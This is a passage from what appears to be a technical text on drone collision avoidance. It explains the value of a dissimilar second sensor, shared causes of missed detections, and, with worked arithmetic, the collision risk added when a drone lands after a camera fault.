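### A second sensor and shared causes of failure

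A second sensor can find an aircraft that the camera missed, and it helps most if it works differently from the camera. Radar works in haze and darkness, while a second camera beside the first is affected by the same fog and glare. If two different networks share one camera, as in the Runway Sign Classifier, neither can detect anything the camera fails to capture.

Even dissimilar sensors can have trouble detecting the same types of aircraft. Suppose 10% of intruders are gliders, and that the camera and radar each miss half of the gliders and 5% of everything else. Each sensor then misses 9.5% of intruders. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 0.9% of intruders. If their misses are independent only within each type of aircraft, both miss the same 2.7%, including 25% of the gliders. The developer therefore has to measure how often both sensors miss the same aircraft,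 separately for the types that are hardest to detect.

The two sensors may also share a power supply, a clock, a tracker or a computer, and a fault in any of these can disable both. A small drone may not be able to carry radar.

### What the aircraft does when the camera fails

A monitor is useful only if the aircraft can respond safely to its warnings. A drone that loses its view could warn its remote pilot, slow down, descend below most crewed traffic, land, or fly home. Each option has risks. The drone may descend into the path of an aircraft it can no longer see, and flying home keeps it in the air without a working camera.

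The formula for collisions per flight hour gives a rough estimate of this risk. Suppose an encounter on course for an NMAC happens once per 1,000 hours, and the drone takes 5 minutes to land after the monitor reports a fault. The chance of such an encounter during those 5 minutes is about 8 in 100,000. If one NMAC in ten is a collision, the chance of a collision is about 8 in a million. If the camera fails once per 100 flight hours, these landings add about 8 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. Landing in half the time would halve the added risk.

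This estimate assumes that the monitor detects the fault immediately. If haze obscures the camera's view for an hour before the monitor reacts, the drone is exposed for 13 times as long.
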